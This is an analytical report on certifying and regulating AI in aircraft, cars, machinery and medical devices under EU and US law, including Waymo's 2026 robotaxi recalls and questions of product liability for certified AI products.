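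One proposal in that issue would give an AI system credit for the accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that explains the paper, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for a required assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. A better average can hide a new kind of accident, as with the scan program's overall error rate.

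EASA has also begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which reach aviation mainly through aviation law because the sector is in Section B. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still listed only the first proposal.

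The FAA has so far set out a general direction for its work on learned software, but not detailed requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. Version 2 of the scan program would be learned AI. The agency warns that a learning system may become less safe as it adapts. It also tells its staff and industry not to personify AI, because responsibility "rests with the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

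The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would provide the most practical route to approval. Engineers would group the network and its data processing into a "machine learning constituent" and assess it as a single unit, with special rules for data and training. The rest of the aircraft would follow the existing standards, which would treat the constituent as an ordinary component.

The committee began work in 2019, and its first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. It had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

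| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance, not binding | No components at levels A and B, no reinforcement learning, no level 3 AI |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed; comments closed on 12 August | Excludes artificial general intelligence |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | No level 3 AI, and no reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid or generative AI |
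| FAA roadmap | Published, not binding | Sets no detailed approval requirements; treats learning AI separately |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Only supervised learning, fixed in service, up to level C |

These limits exclude the systems that the old methods cover least well, but they are reasonable because nobody has yet shown how to replace tracing for a network whose failure could bring down an airliner. Version 3 of the scan program, whose general-purpose model changes, would be outside the draft standard even if it performed a harmless function on an aircraft.

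### Self-certification and type approval for cars

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale. The agency can test cars afterwards, investigate complaints and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The federal standards cover things like brakes and lights, but none sets a driving test for an automated system. States can add their own conditions, and California requires a permit for driverless cars.

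EU law requires an authority to examine and approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Other member states recognise this type approval, and many of its technical requirements come from UN regulations. The system works well for brakes, because a test can show whether the car stops within the required distance, but nobody can write a similar test for all the situations a driver might meet.

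The UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling dangers throughout the company.

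The regulation works very differently from a brake test. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulation relies less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety case, its management system and monitoring in service.

The forum also prepared a parallel text for countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the text combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, with reporting after deployment. It would affect American manufacturers only if the United States adopted it into law.

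A follow-up group on the UN rules is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its GlobalAutoRegs agenda includes end-to-end systems. In these systems, one network turns camera images more or less directly into steering and braking, so an authority can't separately check whether the car detected a cyclist and whether it responded correctly.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the company has to explain how it has dealt with each one or why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe one method of testing.

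Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will not drive in closed freeway lanes. It might divide this into three smaller claims:

1. The car recognises cones, barriers and closure signs.
2. If these conflict with its map, it treats the lane as closed.
3. If it enters a closed lane anyway, it leaves or stops safely.

The company then needs evidence for each claim, such as results from real construction sites at night and simulations with missing cones. An assessor would ask what could make the claims false, such as a lorry hiding the signs or a police officer directing traffic against the markings. Under UL 4600, the company must also track measurements after deployment that would show if a claim no longer holds. An incident in a closed lane is then evidence against a specific part of the argument, even if nobody is hurt.

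ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to the AI inside a road vehicle. It supplements older vehicle standards on faulty equipment and on functions that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. Companies set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its training data, test it, use the results to argue that it is safe, and monitor its performance on the road. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), a report with no mandatory requirements, describes the ISO document as covering the entire life cycle of AI development and deployment.

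Safety cases suit AI better than coverage targets because they can combine statistics, simulations and limits on use. They work just as well for ordinary software. Their weakness is that the company writing the argument wants it to succeed. After a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An authority assessing a neural network's safety case needs access to the underlying data and staff who can find weak claims.

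### Waymo's recalls in November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the state's reasons. Three cars had separately driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The state's motor vehicle department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

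About a week later, the company filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, although The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. It had reportedly already sent an update for the traffic-direction problem but was still developing a remedy for closed lanes.

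Faults in deployed software can be corrected quickly. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it could stop freeway rides at once and send every car the same update without waiting for owners to visit a garage. But every car with the same software can also make the same mistake. Until the remedy was ready, the main protection was the restriction on where the cars could drive. In safety-case terms, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain because it could no longer support its claim about freeways.

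Under the American system, these problems appeared on public roads before a federal authority had examined the company's evidence on closed lanes. The UN approach would have required a safety argument first, but an assessor might have accepted a plausible one and missed the same gap. Both systems therefore need monitoring. There is much less room to correct problems this way in airliners, because an aircraft can't stop mid-flight to wait for a software update.

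A software recall also does not prove that the correction works. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall in 2026, after cars had driven past signs showing that a ramp was closed. The November incidents suggest that the first correction did not cover every way a road can be closed. Waymo's system combines learned and hand-written parts, so the fault may not be in a neural network. If it is, passing a test at the Burlingame site after training on images of it would be weak evidence that the cars can handle the next construction zone. Before reopening the freeways, the authorities would need results from sites that Waymo's engineers had not used to develop the correction.

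## One law for AI or separate sector laws: the EU dispute over machinery and medical devices

Aviation and vehicle authorities can write their own rules for learned software because the EU AI Act leaves those sectors mostly to them. Makers of machinery and medical devices asked for the same arrangement. In July 2026 EU lawmakers granted it for machinery and refused it for medical devices, but a separate reform of the MDR may reverse that refusal.

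### How the AI in a product becomes high-risk

For regulated products, the AI Act relies on existing product law to determine which AI is high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system has to meet two conditions:

1. It is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I, or it is such a product itself.
2. That law requires a third party, usually a notified body, to assess the product.

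Both conditions must hold, as *KI-VO* (Fuderer and Juknat, 2025) explained to a German symposium on medical device law. The scan program is itself a medical device, so version 2 meets the first condition whether or not it is a safety component. It meets the second because the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that the only devices that can fall outside the high-risk category are a narrow group that makers may certify themselves, such as some in class I.

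A change in device law can therefore change a product's status under the AI Act. If the proposed revision of Rule 11 moved an app for mild eczema into class I, the app would no longer need an outside check or count as high-risk.

The AI Act also treats versions 1 and 2 of the scan program differently, although the MDR treats them alike. Version 1 most likely isn't an AI system, so only the company behind version 2 will have to meet the AI Act's requirements in addition to the MDR's.

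### The narrower "safety component"

The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The old definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Lawmakers kept both parts but added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. According to recital 7, features meant only for convenience, user assistance, automation or better performance have no safety function.

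Suppose a lift has three AI features. A camera that stops the doors from closing on a child's hand clearly has a safety function, while a program that shortens waiting times by predicting where the lift will be called next does not. A program that adjusts the lift's speed to save electricity is the hardest to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, but it still falls under the second part of the definition if a malfunction could make the lift brake violently.

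The lift maker could cite recital 7, which says that the old definition could classify too many systems as high-risk. But the binding text still covers dangerous malfunctions, so the amendment may exclude fewer systems than the recital suggests.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to these products, alongside each sector's own law.

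Section B covers aircraft, cars, trains, ships' equipment and, since July 2026, machinery. Under the amended Article 2(2), very little of the AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products. The main exceptions are the test in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real conditions, and the Act's closing provisions. Under several of those provisions, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for the sector.

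The two sections therefore need not lead to different safety requirements. A company under Section A finds the requirements in the AI Act itself, while a company under Section B has to wait for the Commission to write them into its sector's law. Section B's requirements will depend on how closely the Commission follows the Act.

### The same network in a hospital and a factory

Suppose a company trains a neural network that uses camera images to stop a moving arm before it hits someone. The company sells the network to a maker of factory robots and to a maker of X-ray machines with an arm that swings around the patient. The network is a safety component in both products.

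The X-ray machine is a Section A product. Besides following the MDR, its maker will have to meet the AI Act's requirements from 2 August 2028:

- Risk management: the maker has to look for ways the network could fail, such as not recognising a patient under a blanket.
- Data: the training images have to represent the people the arm will move around, including children and wheelchair users.
- Records: the maker has to document the design, and the system has to log events such as emergency stops.
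- Instructions and oversight: the hospital has to learn how accurate the network is, and its staff must be able to stop the arm themselves.
- Performance: the network has to be accurate enough, cope with disturbances such as dim light, and resist tampering.

The maker must also have a quality management system, monitor the machine after sale and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, the maker can add these duties to the procedures and files it already keeps under the MDR. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

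The robot maker follows the Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230), which applies from January 2027. The Commission has to add AI requirements to it.

| | X-ray machine (Section A) | Factory robot (Section B) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws the maker follows | MDR and AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
| Source of the AI requirements | The AI Act itself | Commission additions to the Machinery Regulation |
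| When they apply | From 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act duties for the hospital or factory | Yes | No |
| AI Act duty on the network's supplier to help the maker | Yes | No |
| Fines | Under the AI Act | Under national machinery law |

### What moves into machinery law

The Commission will add the AI requirements through delegated acts, rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. According to recital 42 of the amendment, these acts must reflect everything on the X-ray maker's list, as well as the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports.

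The recital's list leaves out Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. It requires a hospital to keep the system's logs and assign competent staff to oversee it, and an employer to tell workers before using such a system at their workplace. A factory worker beside the robot will have no right under the AI Act to be told beforehand. The omission has a legal reason, since the Machinery Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers and sellers, while other laws govern safety at work. The list also omits Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to help the maker comply, so the robot maker will have to negotiate for the information it needs.

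The Machinery Regulation already contains some rules on learned behaviour. It requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space.

It is arguable whether a network with frozen weights has self-evolving behaviour. The robot maker could say that the network evolved only during training and is now fixed. If that is right, and no other rule requires a third party to assess the robot, the network does not meet the second condition in Article 6(1), so it would not be high-risk and the new requirements would not apply to it. For many factory systems, this question could matter more than the choice between Section A and Section B.

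The Commission could also adopt the delegated acts late. Under the amendment, they should apply by 2 August 2028 to avoid a legal gap. If they aren't ready, the only AI rules for robots will be those already in the Machinery Regulation. Aviation has been in Section B since the AI Act was adopted in 2024, but its detailed AI rules are still proposals.

### Why medical devices stayed in Section A

During the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well. According to Taylor Wessing, the compromise of 7 May 2026 did not include the move. MedTech Europe (2026), the European association of device makers, wrote the same day that this was "not the outcome" it had sought. It attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe, DIGITALEUROPE (which represents technology companies) and COCIR (makers of medical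 imaging and health IT) had jointly lobbied Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

Device makers may still be spared some duplicated work. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties for Section A products if the sector's law offers equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt these rules by 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk requirements apply to products. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine the two sets of procedures.

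Risk management is an obvious candidate, because the MDR already requires it in detail. The AI Act's rules on training data are a poor candidate, since the MDR has no direct equivalent. The Commission cannot use this power to remove the hospital's duties, because Article 2(13) covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 26.

If the Commission uses the power generously, device makers could get much of what they wanted without leaving Section A. A company planning a product for 2028 can't yet know how many duties will still apply to it.

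### The proposal to move them after all

The Commission had already proposed moving the MDR and the IVDR to Section B as part of a separate reform of both regulations. Trevino dates that proposal to 16 December 2025. Parliament and the Council were still considering it when they kept devices in Section A in July 2026.

Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned that exceptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The report and the warning suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B, at least in some form.

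The EU's health ministers have also agreed on a common position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. The Council adopted it on 8 December. That day, TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress in its statement *Medizinprodukte* but objected to weaker safety requirements for AI. The objection is consistent with either a full move to Section B or a more limited exemption.

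The full Parliament still has to adopt its position. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the vote would be in December, and no result was known by 8 December. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on one text, so the AI Act's current treatment of devices remains law for now.

### Arguments for and against the move

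MedTech Europe argues that the risk from a device's AI can't be separated from the risk of the device. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a continuous glucose monitor. The monitor's AI can harm a patient only through what the monitor does, and the MDR already requires the maker to examine that. The association says a separate procedure for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check".

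This argument is persuasive where the two laws require the same work. If the scan program's maker has already analysed what happens when the program misses a tumour, repeating the analysis for the other law helps nobody. But the claim that there would be no additional check is overstated. If the training scans for version 2 include very few patients with scarred lungs, for example, the AI Act will require the company to look for such gaps in its data. Under the MDR, a careful notified body might ask about the training scans, but no provision expressly requires the company to examine them. Even a June 2026 presentation published by BVMed (2026), the German association of device makers, states that device law does not expressly address AI-specific risks.

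The association also argues that a move to Section B would preserve the AI Act's requirements and change only how they reach the manufacturer. That depends on the wording of the reform. The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, objects that the proposed Article 5(8) of the MDR only requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account in its delegated acts. The Bundesärztekammer believes this would allow the Commission to lower them. It also wants the article to mention human oversight and the duties of hospitals and doctors who use the systems.

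The doctors' association would rather keep devices in Section A. If lawmakers move them anyway, it wants the change to take effect only once the replacement rules are in force. This seems a reasonable minimum. In the 2026 amendment, lawmakers at least gave the Commission a list of requirements for machinery and a date by which they should apply. A looser instruction would be harder to justify for devices, where a mistake can kill a patient.

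The TÜV-Verband made a similar complaint when negotiations began in September. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* described the plan as a "Sektor-Exit" from the AI Act in the slipstream of the MDR reform.

The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups, welcomed the reform in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. The vote shows broad support for simpler device rules, but not necessarily for changing the AI Act.

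### Who would gain commercially

Device makers would save money if they no longer had to prove compliance with two laws. A 2021 study led by the think tank CEPS for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000. Most of that cost doesn't apply to device makers, because the MDR already requires them to have such a system. Their extra costs are for the parts the MDR doesn't cover, such as data checks, and for the notified body's time.

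Those costs matter most to small companies, which make up 93% of the German medical technology industry, according to acatech, Germany's academy of engineering. The 2026 amendment reduces the burden somewhat by letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system under the AI Act, an option previously limited to the very smallest firms.

The TÜV-Verband also has money at stake, since several of its members are notified bodies that charge for assessments. In the German parliament's lobby register, its *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026) lists the association's aims as protecting independent testing and keeping regular recertification. The reform would abolish the fixed five-year recertification cycle, as Trevino also notes. Under Section B, notified bodies would keep their medical device customers but might lose the additional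 AI work.

A company that supplies AI to several industries has a reason to prefer Section A. The supplier of the camera network could prepare one set of evidence for its hospital customers and reuse it for lifts or toys. If each sector has its own version of the AI requirements, the supplier will have to follow several texts that may diverge. A single medical law is simpler for a company that makes only medical devices.

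These interests explain why device makers call the second assessment duplication while the companies that would carry it out regard it as protection, but they don't show which side is right.

### Who is allowed to certify AI

Under the AI Act, a notified body for medical devices can assess AI only if an EU state designates it for that work. ZVEI's *AI Act und MDR/IVDR* (2025), a letter from the German electrical and digital industry to the country's health ministry, pointed out that this also applies to bodies already designated under the MDR.

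E-HEALTH-COM (2026), a German health IT magazine, cites BVMed's figure of 51 notified bodies for medical devices. BVMed wants German law to state clearly that the authorities already responsible for devices will also be responsible for AI in them. It warns that disputes over responsibility could otherwise cause delays or duplicate structures. The industry already experienced delays after the MDR replaced the older device rules, when there were too few notified bodies for the number of products and the EU had to extend the transition periods.

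The 2026 amendment is meant to prevent another shortage. A body that applies under several product laws will need only one application for the AI Act. Where a sector's law provides for it, the authorities will also examine the body's competence under that law and the AI Act in one procedure.

The amendment also introduces codes that specify what a body may assess:

- AIP codes refer to the product law, such as the MDR.
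- AIB codes cover biometric systems, such as face recognition.
- AIH codes describe the type of AI technology, whatever product contains it.

A notified body would need the AIP code for medical devices and an AIH code that covers neural networks to assess version 2 of the scan program. Version 3 relies on a general-purpose model, so it might need a different AIH code. A hospital supplier that switches versions could then have to find another notified body. The codes are a sensible way to check competence, because expertise in pacemakers doesn't qualify someone to judge training data. They also reduce the number of bodies available for any one product.

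Existing notified bodies for Section A products can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions from 27 July 2026 until 27 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk requirements start to apply to products. A body without an AI designation by then will have to stop this work just as demand is likely to rise. The grace period for AI systems already on sale will limit that rise somewhat.

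If medical devices moved to Section B, their notified bodies would no longer need a designation under the AI Act, which would ease the shortage. But someone would still have to make sure those bodies understand AI. The MDR's list of codes includes one for devices with software but none specifically for machine learning, so the reform would need to fill that gap too.

### Working without standards

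Notified bodies and manufacturers also lack most of the standards they need. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has legal effect so far. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, lawmakers gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

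Without a standard on accuracy, the maker of version 2 has to propose its own way of measuring missed tumours and persuade the notified body that the method is adequate. Two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same program, and a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one.

For some products, the lack of standards also means that the manufacturer needs a notified body. A toy maker can normally assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. Recital 20 of the amendment confirms that adding a high-risk AI system does not remove this option. But under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the option is available only if the toy maker also follows harmonised standards, or technical specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, a toy with an AI safety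 component needs a notified body.

The amendment calls for further standards that combine the AI requirements with those of each sector, so that companies can avoid repeating tests and paperwork. These standards depend on the general AI standards, so they will come even later. Until there are AI standards for machinery, machinery makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. If medical devices also move to Section B, their makers will need a similar rule, or following the new AI standards won't give them a presumption of conformity under the MDR.

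## What a certificate is worth in court

Suppose a patient sues the company behind version 2 of the scan program over a missed tumour, and the company's lawyer shows the judge its MDR certificate. In the EU, the certificate is only evidence, whereas in the United States the strictest form of FDA approval can end most lawsuits before trial. The class that lawmakers choose for certification therefore also affects what a victim has to prove, and sometimes whether she can sue.

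### Breach and compliance under the 2024 Directive

Article 7(2)(f) of the European Union's 2024 Directive requires courts to consider relevant safety requirements when they decide whether a product was defective. Article 10(2)(b) helps victims more, because it requires courts to presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. For example, a breach of the rules on electrical shielding would not trigger the presumption for a patient whose tumour the program missed.

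The directive doesn't presume that a certified product is safe, and a company can't escape liability just by showing that it met every requirement. Under Article 11(1)(d), it has a defence only if compliance itself caused the defect. The defence would apply if a law required scan programs to hide every mark they rated less than 50% likely to be a tumour, and this hid a patient's tumour, but not if the law merely allowed that design.

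Courts must also consider recalls, but under Recital 34 a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect. This is sensible, because companies might otherwise hesitate to recall dangerous products.

The documents submitted for a certificate can matter more in court than the certificate itself. The company can use the test results it gave the notified body to rebut a presumption. But if the patient obtains those results through disclosure and they show a weakness, the certification file becomes her best evidence.

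### Which AI Act duties count

Law firms broadly agree that a breach of the AI Act can lead to the presumption that a product is defective. Bird & Bird and Taylor Wessing link the Act's safety requirements to the Product Liability Directive's test for defects. They leave open whether every duty in the Act is a product safety requirement.

Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) divides the duties into two groups. Requirements on accuracy, cybersecurity, training data and information for users concern the product, so a breach bears directly on whether the product is defective. Requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring concern the company's procedures. Freshfields doubts that breaches of these count, because a company can neglect its paperwork and still make a safe product. But the article later gives a missing risk management system as an example of a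 breach that could trigger the presumption.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight is a feature of the product as well as a procedure, because companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Recital 46 of the directive also applies the presumption to products that lack legally required logging, although a log would not have found the patient's tumour. A requirement therefore seems to count even if it protects people only indirectly.

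The duty on training data is the clearest case. Suppose the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, and a patient with scarred lungs proves that version 2 was trained on almost no scans from people like her. She has a strong argument that this breach concerns the risk that harmed her. The company would then have to show that the program was safe enough for such patients anyway.

### When lawmakers remove or delay a duty

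Each AI Act duty that lawmakers remove or postpone takes away a possible ground for the presumption, unless another safety law contains the same duty. For the duty on training data, the results would be:

| Product | Can a breach of the data duty support the presumption? |
|---|---|
| Version 1 | No, since it most likely isn't an AI system |
| Version 2, on sale before August 2028 and not significantly changed | No, unless it is intended for public authorities and the harm comes after their 2030 deadline |
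| A rival network first sold in 2029 | Yes, under the AI Act |
| A high-risk AI system in a factory robot first sold in 2029 | Yes, if the Commission has added the duty to machinery law |
| A medical network first sold in 2029, after a move to Section B | Only if medical device law then contains the duty |

Even if version 2 and its rival had the same gap in their training scans, a private-hospital patient in 2032 could rely on the presumption only if the hospital used the rival. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that the delay could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the Act. People harmed by those systems would then never be able to rely on the presumption.

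Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, is more optimistic about moving the safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. It expects courts to consider a breach of these requirements under either law, since the move is not meant to reduce protection. That is right if the Commission copies the requirements fully and on time.

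Reed Smith points out that the presumption can still rest on general product safety law or on sector rules about, for example, mechanical and electrical hazards. A patient can also use the directive's other presumptions, and she can argue that the public is entitled to expect representative training data even if no statute requires it. But she has to persuade the judge that the program was unsafe, which is harder than pointing to a rule it broke.

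### American approval and the right to sue

American patients' rights depend heavily on how a medical device reached the market. A 1976 federal law forbids states from setting safety requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. Product liability is mostly state law, so a manufacturer can argue that a verdict against its design amounts to a forbidden state requirement. When federal law overrides state law in this way, lawyers call it pre-emption.

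In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance did not block a state-law claim over the design of a Medtronic pacemaker. Lora Lohr had needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The FDA had checked only that it was substantially equivalent to an older device and had not required that particular design, so the claim did not conflict with any federal requirement.

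Twelve years later, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court reached the opposite result, holding by eight votes to one that the federal law barred claims over a balloon catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had premarket approval. The judges noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval, compared with 20 hours on a 510(k). After approval, a manufacturer can't change the design in ways that affect safety without the agency's permission.

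*Riegel* allows "parallel" claims, in which the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. Suppose the FDA had given version 2 premarket approval with a plan for retraining, and the company released a retrained network that had failed the plan's tests. A patient could argue that the company broke both the federal requirement and an equivalent state duty, but not that the FDA should have demanded stricter tests.

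Most patients harmed by AI devices are in the same position as Lohr, because nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's list came through a 510(k). The law is less certain for the few De Novo devices, because the FDA sets special controls for each new type of device, and a manufacturer could argue that these controls block a state-law claim that would require something different.

American patients are therefore often treated with devices that have little clinical evidence to support them, but they usually keep the right to sue. Their claims must still succeed under state law, which may not treat software as a product. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Compliance is relevant but doesn't rule out a finding of defect, and the European position is similar.

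A court may not let the jury hear about a 510(k) clearance. In *Cisson v. C.R. Bard* (2016), a case about pelvic mesh, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude evidence of the clearance. The judge had decided that the evidence had little relevance to safety and was likely to confuse the jury. A company that relied on a 510(k) for the scan program could therefore find the clearance almost useless as a defence.

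### When patients can sue the certifier

Victims have the most reason to sue a certifier when the manufacturer has no money left. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP collapsed after French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system.

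Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. She argued that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court left the conditions for compensating patients to national law.

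Schmitt lost in Germany because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. French courts were more willing to find fault. In 2018 the Court of Cassation overturned a judgment that had cleared the certifier. Appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris held it liable for negligence in 2021, and the Court of Cassation upheld its liability in 2023. The French courts relied partly on PIP's purchases of approved gel, which were too small for the number of implants it made.

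Notified bodies now have stricter duties under the MDR, which requires them to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years. A notified body that never did so would be in a much weaker position today. The 2024 Directive does not make notified bodies strictly liable, because its list of liable businesses includes manufacturers and importers but not certifiers. A patient suing one therefore has to prove fault under national law. If the manufacturer is insolvent and nobody else is liable, Article 8(5) allows but doesn't require states to compensate victims through a special scheme.

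With AI, warning signs are more likely to appear in data than in a warehouse. Suppose the company's monitoring report shows that version 2's miss rate rose from 4% to 9% on new scanners, and the notified body renews the certificate without asking why. The patient would have a good argument that the notified body ignored evidence of a problem. Her case would be much weaker if nobody had measured results on the new scanners and no standard required it. The missing AI standards make it harder to show what a careful certifier would have done.

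### California's SB 813

Some lawmakers have proposed giving certificates much more weight in court. Under the first version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If an AI product was certified when it caused harm, the defendant would have had a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

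Supporters argued that private experts could adapt safety standards faster than a government agency. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill as a predictable framework that avoided heavy-handed regulation, but cautioned against deciding too early who should certify AI systems.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, imagines a company that notices serious problems with certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer under the bill. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

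The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already give a company credit for following good safety standards. On that view, an automatic defence would matter mainly where the standards were poor. This seems to be the strongest objection to such a defence, especially for AI, where certifiers still lack agreed tests.

The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, first agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, but the bill no longer contained that presumption when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. In the final text, shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. Failure to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

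The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to set the criteria for recognising auditors. BSA, which represents software companies, objected that the law could create an expectation that companies need a state-recognised auditor. A claimant's lawyer might ask a jury why a developer never had its model audited.

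### Immunity in return for disclosure

A developer could obtain protection without any outside check under the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced in June 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) covers errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to:

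- publish a model card describing the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations;
- publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden ones, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- tell professionals about its known limitations and the ways it can fail.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. If it missed the deadline, it could lose immunity for later harm that the delay caused. Version 3's model changes every month, so its developer might have to revise the documents constantly.

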